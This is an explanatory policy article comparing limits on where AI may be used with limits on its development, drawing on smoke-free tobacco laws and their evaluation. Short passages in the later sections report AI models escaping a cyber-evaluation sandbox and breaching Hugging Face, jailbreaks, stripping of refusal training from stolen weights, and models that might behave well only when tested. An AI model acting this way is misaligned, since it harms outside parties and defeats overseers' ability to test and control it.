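# Restricting where AI may be used as an alternative to restricting its development

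## What it means to restrict use instead of development

Governments can limit artificial intelligence (AI) by restricting either how developers build it or where people may use it. Licences for training large models, ceilings on computing power and pauses in research all restrict development. A rule that keeps AI out of exam halls or police cameras restricts use and leaves the technology legal elsewhere. Many countries already treat tobacco this way. Ireland, for example, allows adults to buy cigarettes but bans smoking in pubs.

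### Building, releasing and using

A *development restriction* is a rule on building or training AI models, such as a licence, a compute limit, a pause or a ban. It applies to developers whatever they plan to do with the model. Rules on release apply when a developer offers a finished system to customers or the public, and they may require tests and documents or forbid the sale. Rules on use apply to whoever uses the system, such as a hospital, an employer or a police force.

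The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, treats the development and use of the same software differently. For example, a company might train a face-recognition model, which turns a picture of a face into a mathematical description of its main features. The same model can check that the person holding a phone is its owner, or search for one wanted face among thousands in a railway station.

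The EU AI Act allows a company to build a facial recognition model. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a non-binding guide to the Act's bans. This exemption does not extend to tests in real-world conditions. A city that wanted to try the model on volunteers in the street during carnival would have to follow the Act's rules for such systems or use its special regime for real-world tests. The Act also bans AI tools that build or expand face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security-camera footage, so it does restrict one source of the images needed for a facial recognition search.

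The company may also sell the model, even to the police, because the Act's ban on live face scanning by police applies only to use. Sale falls under the rules for *high-risk AI systems*, which the Act allows under conditions. These are systems for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring or identifying people at a distance. An amending regulation, the subject of the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the conditions. They now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

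Using a face to unlock a phone is lawful and exempt from the high-risk conditions. The phone compares one face with one stored record, which the Act calls verification. *Recital 17*, in the Act's preamble, justifies the exemption on the grounds that verification has a minor effect on people's rights compared with systems that may process the faces of a great many people without their active involvement.

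The ban applies to scanning a crowd. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police who install mobile face-recognition cameras in a shopping mall to find wanted individuals. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies only if the system identifies people remotely and in real time, in a space open to the public, for law enforcement. Police who film everyone entering a concert and search the recording after an incident do not break the ban, though extra safeguards apply. A shop that scans customers for its own purposes to detect theft does not break it either, and neither does a factory that admits only staff with badges. If national law permits it, even the mall cameras can be lawful in three narrow cases, including a search for a kidnapping victim.

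A *setting-based restriction* forbids or limits a technology in a named place, institution or activity and leaves it lawful elsewhere. It falls mainly on the *deployer*, the body that uses an AI system, whereas a development restriction falls on the *provider*, the body that develops the system or puts it on the market. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines both terms. According to the European Commission's guidelines, an employer who uses AI to infer the emotions of staff at work breaks the law regardless of the supplier's terms of use, unless the purpose is medical or concerns safety.

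### How smoke-free laws arose

American governments first tried to reduce smoking by warning people of the risk, and only later restricted where they could smoke. In 1964 the US Surgeon General, the federal government's leading voice on public health, reported that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men. Officials and campaigners assumed that smokers who knew the risk would quit. Political scientist Christopher Bailey's *From "Informed Choice" to "Social Hygiene"* (2004) describes how that hope faded. Cigarette consumption per person fell by 3.5 percent in the first year, but some 37 percent of the population still smoked in 1970.

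Evidence on *secondhand smoke*, the smoke people breathe in from others' tobacco, changed the argument. It concerned harm to people such as waitresses in smoky restaurants, who had not accepted the risk as smokers could claim to have done. Even a report that the tobacco industry's lobby commissioned in 1978 conceded that harm to the non-smoker was "quite a different matter".

In 1972 the Surgeon General warned that smoking in a closed room or car could build up dangerous levels of carbon monoxide. In 1986 another Surgeon General's report concluded that secondhand smoke causes disease in healthy non-smokers, including lung cancer, and the National Academy of Sciences estimated that it raised their lung-cancer risk by 30 percent. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1992 that secondhand smoke killed 3,000 American non-smokers a year. In 1998 a federal judge annulled large sections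 of the agency's report, ruling among other things that the agency had reached its conclusions before carrying out a sound risk assessment.

Estimates of worldwide deaths from second-hand smoke still vary. The World Health Organization (WHO) puts the figure at about 1.3 million a year. A *Lancet* study of September 2026 estimated nearly 1.7 million for 2023, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Second-hand smoke causes 1.7 mln deaths globally*. The study also estimated that 2.7 billion people were exposed, including 767 million children, according to Euronews' *A third of the world's population exposed to second-hand smoke* (2026).

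*Smoke-free laws* forbid smoking in listed places, usually indoor workplaces and public places. The first ones came before most of this evidence. Bailey dates the first statewide ban on smoking in public places to Arizona in 1973, and the first local restrictions on smoking in restaurants to Berkeley, California, in 1977. State and local laws multiplied after the 1986 reports and again after 1992. Congress banned smoking on domestic flights of up to two hours in 1987, and extended the ban to flights of up to six hours two years later. By the start of 2000, 47 states and the District of Columbia restricted public smoking, but many of those laws were weak. Some required only a designated smoking area, which didn't have to be strictly separated from the rest of the room, and only California and Utah had made smoking illegal in most public areas.

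Local governments could move first because no federal law stopped them, but they did not have the same freedom over cigarette packets. In 1965, after heavy lobbying by the industry, Congress required a small-print health warning on packets and barred states and cities from requiring more. This is called *pre-emption*, which means that a higher level of government prevents a lower one from making its own, often stricter, rules. A national AI law that stopped cities from banning police use of face recognition would also be pre-emption.

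On 29 March 2004, Ireland became the first country to ban indoor smoking in bars, restaurants and workplaces. According to an Irish Times opinion article, *Smoking ban has important lessons for Ireland's approach to climate issues*, policymakers feared widespread disobedience and the hospitality trade warned of big revenue losses. The article credits Mandate, the union that represented bar workers, with swinging public support behind the ban. Environmental health officers enforced the law, with fines of €3,000.

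An international treaty helped the idea spread. Article 8 of the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control requires its members, 182 of them by July 2023, to make indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places smoke-free. More countries have ratified the treaty than have carried it out. *State of the literature discussing smoke-free policies globally* (Teed, Robichaud and colleagues, 2024) cites WHO's 2023 report, which found comprehensive smoke-free laws in 74 countries and none in 128 other jurisdictions, 42 of them rich. WHO's latest count is 79 countries, with a third of the world's people, according to the Pan American Health Organization's release *Tobacco control efforts protect 6.1 billion people*. Indonesia, Malaysia and Sierra Leone are among the countries added since 2022.

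### Why compare AI with smoking

Smoking was already widespread, lawful and profitable when governments began to restrict where people could smoke. About half of American men smoked in 1966. According to Bailey, the tobacco industry was worth $8 billion in that decade and employed some two million people directly or indirectly, and its supporters chaired a third of the committees in the House of Representatives. Few opponents of smoking wanted to prohibit it. The president of the American Cancer Society told Congress in 1964 that his organisation opposed prohibition.

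The United States made little progress in controlling tobacco itself. Congress exempted it from virtually every federal consumer safety law. The Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over cigarettes in the 1990s, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it had none, and Congress did not grant that authority until 2009. Over the same years, rules about where people could smoke spread from a few towns to nearly every state. Tobacco therefore offers a long record of restricting where a product is used, during a period when American attempts to restrict the product itself had largely failed.

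AI is in a partly similar position. Companies already sell *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of task and so can be used in many settings. The same model may help a pupil with an essay and sort job applications for an employer. A government that cannot or does not want to stop companies from building such models can still decide whether the school and the employer may use them. Supporters of regulating use and supporters of regulating development disagree about whether that is enough. The comparison with smoking is also imperfect, because cigarette smoke harms people nearby while a model's output can travel anywhere.

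### Norms, displacement and compliance

*Norm-based control* influences behaviour through social approval and disapproval, without legal penalties. For example, a host might send guests out to the balcony to smoke, or readers might stop buying from an illustrator because she uses an image generator.

When such pressure lasts, a common behaviour may come to seem abnormal or unacceptable. This process is called *denormalization*, and it can happen whether or not anyone intends it. In polls that Bailey cites, the share of Americans who favoured a total ban on smoking in public places rose from 16 percent in 1978 to 60 percent in 1988. For AI, the equivalent might be a workplace where sending a client an unedited chatbot answer was once an ordinary shortcut but is now embarrassing. Denormalization can lead to a law as well as follow one, which makes the law's own effect harder to isolate.

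*Displacement* is the movement of a restricted behaviour to a place, time or person that the rule does not cover, as when a smoker leaves the bar for the doorway. After Congress took cigarette advertisements off television and radio in 1971, tobacco firms moved the money into print, billboards and sports sponsorship, including a women's tennis tour named after a cigarette brand. Recital 17 of the AI Act addresses displacement in time. Police might hold camera footage for a few minutes and then claim that the search was no longer live, so the recital treats a search after a minor delay as real-time. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place. Police can therefore still search the footage the next morning.

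*Compliance* is the share of covered places or people that obey a rule, as observed or reported. Even a law with full coverage may be obeyed unevenly. Cambodia's smoke-free law covers all eight kinds of place that WHO checks, from hospitals to public transport. In its country profile, WHO (2025) scored compliance there at 10 out of 10 in offices, 5 in restaurants and 4 in cafés, pubs and bars. Those scores are ratings, and counting the ashtrays in a hundred bars would give firmer evidence. For a city that bans face recognition, compliance would mean the share of police units that stop running searches, which are harder for an inspector to detect than smoking.

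### Two ways to measure what a law did

Governments don't assign smoke-free laws at random, so researchers cannot test them as they would test a drug. They mostly rely on records from before and after the law, and a simple comparison of the two misleads because it ignores existing trends. Suppose a region's hospitals admit 200 heart-attack patients a month when a smoke-free law begins, and that number has been falling by two every month for years. Twelve months later, they admit 160. The old trend alone would have brought admissions down to 176, so only 16 of the 40-patient drop could be due to the law.

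An *interrupted time series* corrects for the trend that existed before a law. Researchers collect many measurements at regular intervals, fit a trend to those from before the law, and extend it past the starting date to estimate what would have happened without the law. They then look for a sudden step away from the line or a change in its slope. The method needs a long run of earlier data. It also has to allow for seasons, because the effect of winter ending could otherwise be mistaken for the effect of a law that starts in spring. By itself, it cannot separate the law's effect from that of anything else that began in the same month, such as a rise in tobacco tax.

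The other design, which economists call *difference-in-differences*, compares places with and without a law, before and after it. Suppose admissions fall from 200 to 160 in a city with a new law and from 200 to 180 in a similar city without one. The second city's drop of 20 represents the effect of everything that affected both cities. Subtracting it from the first city's drop of 40 leaves an estimated effect of 20 for the law. A national tax rise would have little influence on this estimate, since it affects both cities.

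The subtraction works only if admissions in the two cities would have changed by the same amount without the law. A city may pass a smoke-free law because its residents are already turning against cigarettes, so its admissions might have fallen faster anyway. Displacement can also distort the result. If smokers drive to the neighbouring city's bars, more people there breathe smoke, its admissions fall more slowly, and the law looks more effective than it was.

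Both designs need counts of the same thing, collected in the same way before and after the rule began. For smoking bans, hospital admission records provide those counts. To study a ban on an AI use this way, someone would need to have recorded how often police ran face searches, or how often pupils used chatbots, before the ban.

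## The argument over regulating AI's use or its development

American state legislators introduced over 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). Some of these laws regulate the companies that train models, and others regulate the businesses that apply them or ordinary users. People who oppose regulating training often ask lawmakers to "regulate use, not development", but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

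Dean Ball, a policy writer, distinguished use-level from conduct-level regulation in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (2024). Use-level regulation sets rules for AI in particular settings, such as classrooms, police departments and insurance companies. Conduct-level regulation forbids acts such as fraud or theft regardless of the tool used, and needs new law only where AI makes a new crime possible. Ball prefers regulating conduct. He cites the EU's ban on using AI to infer emotions at work, and sees no obvious reason to forbid a chatbot from reading an employee's face when a manager may lawfully do so.

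Restricting the settings where AI may be used is a form of use-level regulation. A ban on emotion detectors in offices applies even when a detector would harm nobody, just as a smoke-free law forbids smoking in an empty bar. An argument for punishing bad conduct therefore does not by itself justify restricting settings.

### The case for regulating use

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups and would gain from lighter rules on them, argues for regulating AI's use rather than its development because harm arises in use. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), Perault writes that the law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer but has no separate regime for how hammers are made. Fraud and civil rights violations are already illegal, with or without AI. Perault would rather the government give prosecutors technical training and help agencies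 share information than write rules about the mathematics of a model.

Some failures appear only in use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but did far worse in hospitals. A rule about how the company trained the tool would probably not have caught the problem.

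The hammer example is weaker than it looks because the law holds makers responsible as well as users. A manufacturer is liable if a defect makes the hammer's head fly off, and regulators examine medicines and aircraft before anyone may sell them. Users should answer for what they do with a tool, but that doesn't settle whether its maker should also be responsible.

Supporters of use rules also argue that the same model can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Jeremy Howard, who runs an AI research company, objected to a Californian bill on large models in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024). He compares a model to a word processor or a web browser, whose maker cannot ensure that nobody ever misuses it. He asked legislators to regulate AI in high-risk areas instead, naming healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. According to Computing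 and Society's *How should AI be regulated?*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng makes a similar comparison with an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng would regulate those products rather than the motor.

Fake product reviews illustrate the case for regulating use. A customer and a spammer may type the same request, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart, so the law has to deal with whoever posts the review. Existing agencies can often regulate uses of AI under current law. *The US Must Prioritize Use-Case AI Regulation* (Diallo, 2023) describes how the American consumer finance regulator applied a decades-old credit law to lenders that use AI. The regulator told them to make sure their models did not discriminate and to explain each refusal in detail. Diallo concedes that when several agencies regulate one product, their rules may be inconsistent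 and leave people with weaker protection.

Jérémie Harris, who advises governments on AI security, argued the opposite to Canadian members of parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca. He said nobody can list all the uses of a system like ChatGPT, so regulators who address them one by one will never catch up. He was speaking only of the more extreme risks, some of which he thinks come from the model itself. Whether a face-recognition model does harm depends heavily on where people use it, but an ability to help design a biological weapon is dangerous almost everywhere outside a few secure laboratories, so a list of permitted settings adds little.

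A third premise is that trained models are easy to copy. Training a model produces its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone who holds the file can duplicate it. John deVadoss argued in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2026 that controlling the model itself is futile because nobody can recall it after its release. Howard had argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that limits on access would leave the most powerful technology solely to groups rich enough to train their own models, or ruthless enough to obtain one by blackmail, bribery or theft.

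If a release is irreversible, though, that is also a reason to act before it happens. Before release, a government can still influence who gets the model. Once thousands of people have downloaded it, the government can do little except regulate how they use it. The premise also applies to some models more than others. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard distinguishes *release*, publishing the weights, from *deployment*, running the model inside a product or service. A company that only deploys its model keeps the weights and can shut off access. Howard noted that the largest American developers mostly worked this way at the time.

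The fourth premise is that rules on development burden small developers most. Perault argues that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers to a complicated law and a startup cannot, so licensing would protect the firms that already lead. Howard expected the California bill to put audits, fees and legal risk on volunteers and small firms that share their models freely. The version the legislature passed later that year, which the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and some expensive modifications of them. A threshold like that exempts nearly every startup, at least until training at that scale becomes cheap.

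Ball was replying to Samuel Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had argued that regulating AI by use often reaches much further than regulating the technology. The reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training calculations in President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, concerned a handful of companies, whereas a rule on AI in schools concerns every school. Zvi Mowshowitz, another commentator whom Ball quotes, fears that checking everyone's use of everything would end in universal surveillance. Ball answered that his proposal was to regulate conduct. Hammond agreed that this would be better than the EU's approach, but said it did not weaken the case for using computing thresholds to identify the leading laboratories. A narrow restriction on where AI is used partly avoids Mowshowitz's objection, because inspectors can check whether an employer has bought emotion-detection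 software without watching what staff do at home.

The last premise is legal and applies mainly in the United States. DeVadoss warns that restrictions on publishing models may violate the constitutional protection of free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It is less clear whether this protection extends to model weights, because people don't write them and can't read them as an argument. A limit on computing power would probably be easier to defend, because it restricts an industrial process rather than a publication.

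Rules on use face the same obstacle when the use is speech. Curl and Rozenshtein note that federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii, on the grounds that such broad laws could deter parody and satire. Speech law therefore gives no general reason to prefer regulating use over regulating development, or the reverse. It is an obstacle to a rule against publishing model weights and to a rule against publishing a fake video, but much less of one to a rule against scanning job applicants' faces.

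### Harms that begin outside any regulated setting

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI said that two of its models had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well the unreleased models could carry out cyberattacks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reports that the models got out of the test environment and launched a hack of their own.

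No restriction on where AI may be used would have applied, because the models had no customers and no school, hospital or police force was using them. Laws on conduct would also have been hard to apply. American computer-crime law mainly punishes people who intend to break in, and OpenAI's staff had apparently not chosen Hugging Face as a target. Hugging Face might still sue for negligence, but damages would compensate it for this breach and would not necessarily prevent another.

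Regulators may not hear of such events. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of that duty uncertain. It describes two more incidents from 2026, one in May at RubyGems (a public library of software packages) and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the first and has not said whether it reported the second to the EU's AI Office.

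Theft is another way around rules on use. A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the monitoring that the developer applies to customers, and can strip out much of the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have done the latter with a few examples and as little as $200, according to *Why we should regulate AI before development*, by David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Howard and Janků agree that a secret model may not stay secret, but Howard cites theft as a reason not to restrict who may have models, while Janků cites it as a reason not to build the most dangerous ones. Janků can cite LLaMA, which Meta meant to share only with approved researchers but which soon spread beyond them.

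Setting-based restrictions work best on organisations that regulators can find and penalise. A hospital that breaks one risks a fine and damage to its reputation. A fraudster running a copied model at home is unlikely to be deterred. Perault proposes prosecuting the fraud, which is reasonable for common crimes that each do limited harm, but less useful against a biological attack, where prosecution would start only after people had died.

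Rules on developers would not necessarily stop criminals. The Computing and Society article also summarises an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that safety is not a property of the model. Users can *jailbreak* a model by wording a request to get past its safeguards, so a law that makes companies build in such safeguards may do little against a determined attacker.

The remaining case is loss of control, in which a capable system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. A rule about where AI may be used binds people, who in this case would no longer control what the system does. Estimates of this risk differ enormously. Diallo wrote in 2023 that the real and more immediate threat was AI's mundane capacity as a tool. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, calls an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path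 (quoted in Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The July breach was nowhere near a catastrophe, but it showed that models can cause harm outside the organization developing them before anyone has decided to deploy them.

### Acting before deployment

Janků wants governments to step in before a company starts building. He accepts that tests before release are necessary but gives several reasons they are not enough. Some dangerous abilities appear only after release, when other people retrain a model or connect it to new tools. Within a day of ChatGPT's launch, users had found ways around safeguards that OpenAI had tested thoroughly. A sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and behave well only during it. Competition gives companies a reason to hurry. Some AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, may go on learning after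 release, so the system in use would no longer be the one that was tested.

He concludes that governments should define which systems are too risky to develop and require safety guarantees before developers start work on others. In practice, a developer might have to submit a plan and wait for permission to train a system.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) starts from almost the same doubt about testing but reaches the opposite conclusion. Certifying a system in advance would require regulators to foresee every tool it might use, including tools that do not exist yet, and every context in which it might operate, which the commentary calls practically impossible. It proposes continuous evaluation in the real world instead, similar to how governments oversee driving or medical practice.

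The two proposals differ over what happens after a mistake. Continuous evaluation suits harms that start small and leave time for correction. If a hiring system rejects too many older applicants, an auditor can find the pattern, the employer can switch the system off and the applicants can claim compensation. Janků is concerned with harms that may be irreversible the first time they occur, which real-world evaluation would detect only after they had happened.

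Rules that apply before a model is trained require regulators to predict what it will be able to do, and regulators will sometimes forbid a harmless system or permit a dangerous one. Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, in an interview published by AEI, doubts that the usual methods of product safety transfer to AI. The maker of a medicine has contracts with the people who will handle it and can control the conditions in which it reaches the market. An AI product may combine open-source software from strangers with changes by later developers, and no single company controls the chain. Curl and Rozenshtein add that interventions are less precise the further they are from the harm. For example, a limit on chips or computing power slows medical research along with everything else.

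A government that waits for proof is also predicting that it will be able to repair the first serious failure. That is a safe assumption for chatbots in classrooms but a much riskier one for systems that can attack computer networks.

### Positions between the two

Some researchers take the risks of advanced models seriously but doubt that governments can keep such models scarce. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology, and they think this slower change will determine how quickly AI affects society. They want several kinds of defence and call *resilience* the most neglected. Resilience means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering from it. For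 example, a hospital is resilient if it can still treat patients while its computers are down.

They do not endorse setting-based restrictions. They agree that slowing change can buy valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They think anyone who proposes keeping AI out of a setting should ask whether doing so would protect the people there better than reforming the institution would.

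Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, apply the idea of resilience to American critical infrastructure. They warn that operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. A resilient power company, for instance, might use AI to predict demand as long as its engineers could run the grid without it.

Another middle position is to regulate the developing company as a whole. Its duties would cover security, internal testing and its staff's use of unreleased models, even if it never sold them. The management system proposed in the *Fortune* commentary would partly do this, by replacing a single certificate with continuing oversight. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls for independent evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like that of employees.

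Such evaluators could examine a test like OpenAI's before it ran, which neither a rule for schools nor an inspection of a finished product would allow. They would need a company's cooperation unless the law gave them powers, and they would do nothing about models that criminals have already copied.

### Attempts to restrict development in late 2026

Amodei rejects a halt to development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and that people can build it safely. But he does want development to slow down. His proposals for legislation include required risk assessments, testing and audits, as well as speed limits to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI takes over the work of building better AI.

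Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining* its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key passage. The company mainly wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) presents the announcement as a sequel to his September essay urging a slowdown.

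Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The two estimates measure different things, since one company can lose its place in the race by waiting six weeks and still hardly slow the field, because its competitors keep training. The delay is also voluntary, so Anthropic can end it at any time. Lifland, in the AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal.

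The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, would bind every developer in the United States. According to the sponsors' summary, it would ban developing or deploying any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that is able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

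After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before building and obtain approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is close to what Janků recommends. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" characteristics, including the capacity to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. Its scope would depend largely on how regulators read those definitions, since a broad reading of "deceive humans" could cover many models already on sale.

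Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass Congress, which Republicans then controlled. Democrats won both houses in November, but a bill still needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Casar acknowledged the objection that a mandatory domestic pause makes little sense without an international agreement, which the bill would direct the government to seek.

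On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The groups cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that the technology might someday destroy humanity.

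The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The complaint alleges that the companies' unlawful practices include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. A judge would have to decide whether a general consumer statute allows a court to halt an industry's research, which is a much larger step than ordering a firm to stop running a misleading advertisement.

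One of the plaintiffs, the Alliance for Secure AI, had declined to endorse the Sanders and Casar bill seven weeks earlier. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

### When restricting settings could be enough

Restricting where AI is used could replace restricting its development when the setting itself creates the harm, as with a chatbot in an exam hall. The chatbot gives a pupil an unfair advantage however carefully the developer trained it, so no rule on training would help. The school knows who is in the room and can enforce a ban. If the ban fails one year, the school can change the rule and repeat the exam. Pupils may use the chatbot at home instead, but this does little harm because it does not undermine the exam.

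Automated hiring and emotion detection in offices meet most of these conditions. The employer is identifiable, and the harm falls on particular people who can complain. Enforcement is harder than in an exam hall because a rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision. Inspectors would need records from the employer but would not need to control how anyone trains models.

Critical infrastructure, which Howard names as a suitable area for use rules, only partly meets the conditions. A government could ban power companies from letting AI control the grid. That would protect the public from errors by the companies' own AI systems, but it would not stop an attacker from using a stolen or freely available model to attack the grid. The ban could therefore supplement security rules for developers and better defences at power companies, but not replace them.

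The same holds wherever harm can begin inside the developer's own laboratory, where the likely offender ignores the law, or where the first failure may be too large to repair. In those cases, a government that restricts only where AI is used is relying on developers to keep their models secure and under control voluntarily. Someone who thinks such failures are very unlikely, or that no government can enforce limits on training, may reasonably accept that risk.

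## Before-and-after studies of smoke-free laws: illness, deaths and smoking rates

Supporters of smoke-free laws say the laws protect bystanders, such as bar staff and non-smoking customers, by keeping smoke out of the air they breathe. They also say the laws reduce smoking itself, because smokers with fewer places to light up may cut down or quit. A law could do one without the other. If every smoker in a pub stepped outside and smoked as much as before, the bar staff would breathe cleaner air but cigarette sales would stay the same.

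### The Cochrane review

The broadest summary of the evidence comes from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews and grades medical research. *Legislative smoking bans for reducing harms from secondhand smoke exposure* (Frazer, Callinan and colleagues, 2016) covers 77 studies from 21 countries, including 27 studies from the United States. The search for studies ran to February 2015.

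Thirty-six of the studies were interrupted time series, 23 compared places with and without a law, before and after it began, and the remaining 18 were before-and-after comparisons with no control area. None of the studies was a randomised trial.

The reviewers counted how many studies found a statistically significant reduction, meaning one larger than chance alone would usually produce. They did not average the results because the laws, populations and methods differed too much. Such a reduction appeared in 33 of 43 studies of heart attacks and closely related emergencies. A Cochrane press notice gives the figure as 33 of 44, which includes a study of strokes alone. Five of six studies of strokes found a reduction, as did eight of 11 studies of deaths from smoking-related diseases.

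Results for lung disease were less consistent. Six of 11 studies found fewer hospital admissions for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways, and seven of 12 found fewer for asthma. The seven studies of births had conflicting results. Premature births became less common in Belgium after its bans, but low birth weight did not clearly change. One Irish study found fewer premature births but more underweight babies.

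A count like this gives a study of one small city the same weight as a study of a whole country, and it doesn't measure the size of an effect. The reviewers therefore also graded the evidence, rating it moderate for heart disease, low for deaths, and very low for respiratory and birth outcomes. Studies without random assignment start at "low" on their scale, but the reviewers raised the grade for heart disease because larger reductions tended to follow broader or longer-lasting bans. In Toronto, for example, admissions for angina fell after a workplace ban, and heart admissions fell further after the city extended the ban to restaurants.

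Many of the studies were still at high risk of bias. Only four used chemical tests to check who smoked. Other changes at the time could also have reduced heart disease. Denmark restricted trans fats in food, and doctors in Denmark and Italy changed how they prescribed statins, which lower cholesterol. In a Swiss comparison, heart attacks among older men also fell in the region without a ban.

A later meta-analysis looked only at deaths from heart attacks. *The effect of smoke-free legislation on the mortality rate of acute myocardial infarction* (2019) pooled 16 estimates from ten studies and found an average fall of 8 percent. But the estimates varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to the effect in any one country.

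### Heart attacks, from one town to a whole country

Researchers have studied heart attack admissions more than any other outcome, partly because a smoke-free law might prevent some heart attacks in its first year. Arteries narrow over many years, but a heart attack happens when a clot suddenly forms in one of them. In laboratory experiments, even small amounts of smoke cause changes in the body that make such clots more likely.

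The first striking result came from Helena, Montana, which had a single hospital. The city banned smoking in public places in June 2002 and suspended the ban that December on legal grounds. According to *The Control of Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, a 2009 policy review, people in Helena normally had 80 heart attacks a year. During the ban the annual rate fell 40 percent, to 48, while the rate among patients from outside the city stayed at 36. After the suspension, Helena's rate returned to its old level.

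These annual rates make the study look larger than it was. The ban lasted six months, during which Helena had 24 heart attacks instead of the expected 40, so the finding is based on a difference of 16 patients.

Studies of larger populations mostly found smaller effects. Shetty, DeLeire and colleagues (2009) summarise several of them in *Changes in U.S. Hospitalization and Mortality Rates Following Smoking Bans*. Heart attacks fell by 27 percent in Pueblo, Colorado, compared with nearby communities. Two Italian studies, in Rome and Piedmont, found falls of 7 to 11 percent among younger people. A study of New York State estimated a fall of 8 percent, without checking whether heart attacks had also fallen in neighbouring states that had no bans.

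Scotland banned smoking in enclosed public places in March 2006. Pell and colleagues counted admissions for acute coronary syndrome at nine hospitals that treat more than three million people. The syndrome covers heart attacks and chest pain caused by a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Unlike most researchers, they tested patients for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, to establish who smoked. Admissions fell by 14 percent among smokers, 19 percent among former smokers and 21 percent among people who had never smoked. Non-smokers accounted for two-thirds of the reduction. In England, which did not yet have a comprehensive ban, heart attacks fell by 4 percent over the same period. This makes a general British trend a less likely explanation, but Frazer and colleagues still class the study as having no control group.

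England's law followed in July 2007. Frazer and colleagues describe a study in which Liu and colleagues used an interrupted time series to analyse heart attack admissions in Liverpool. The study found significant reductions among both men and women after allowing for deprivation, with the largest absolute fall in risk among men in the most deprived areas.

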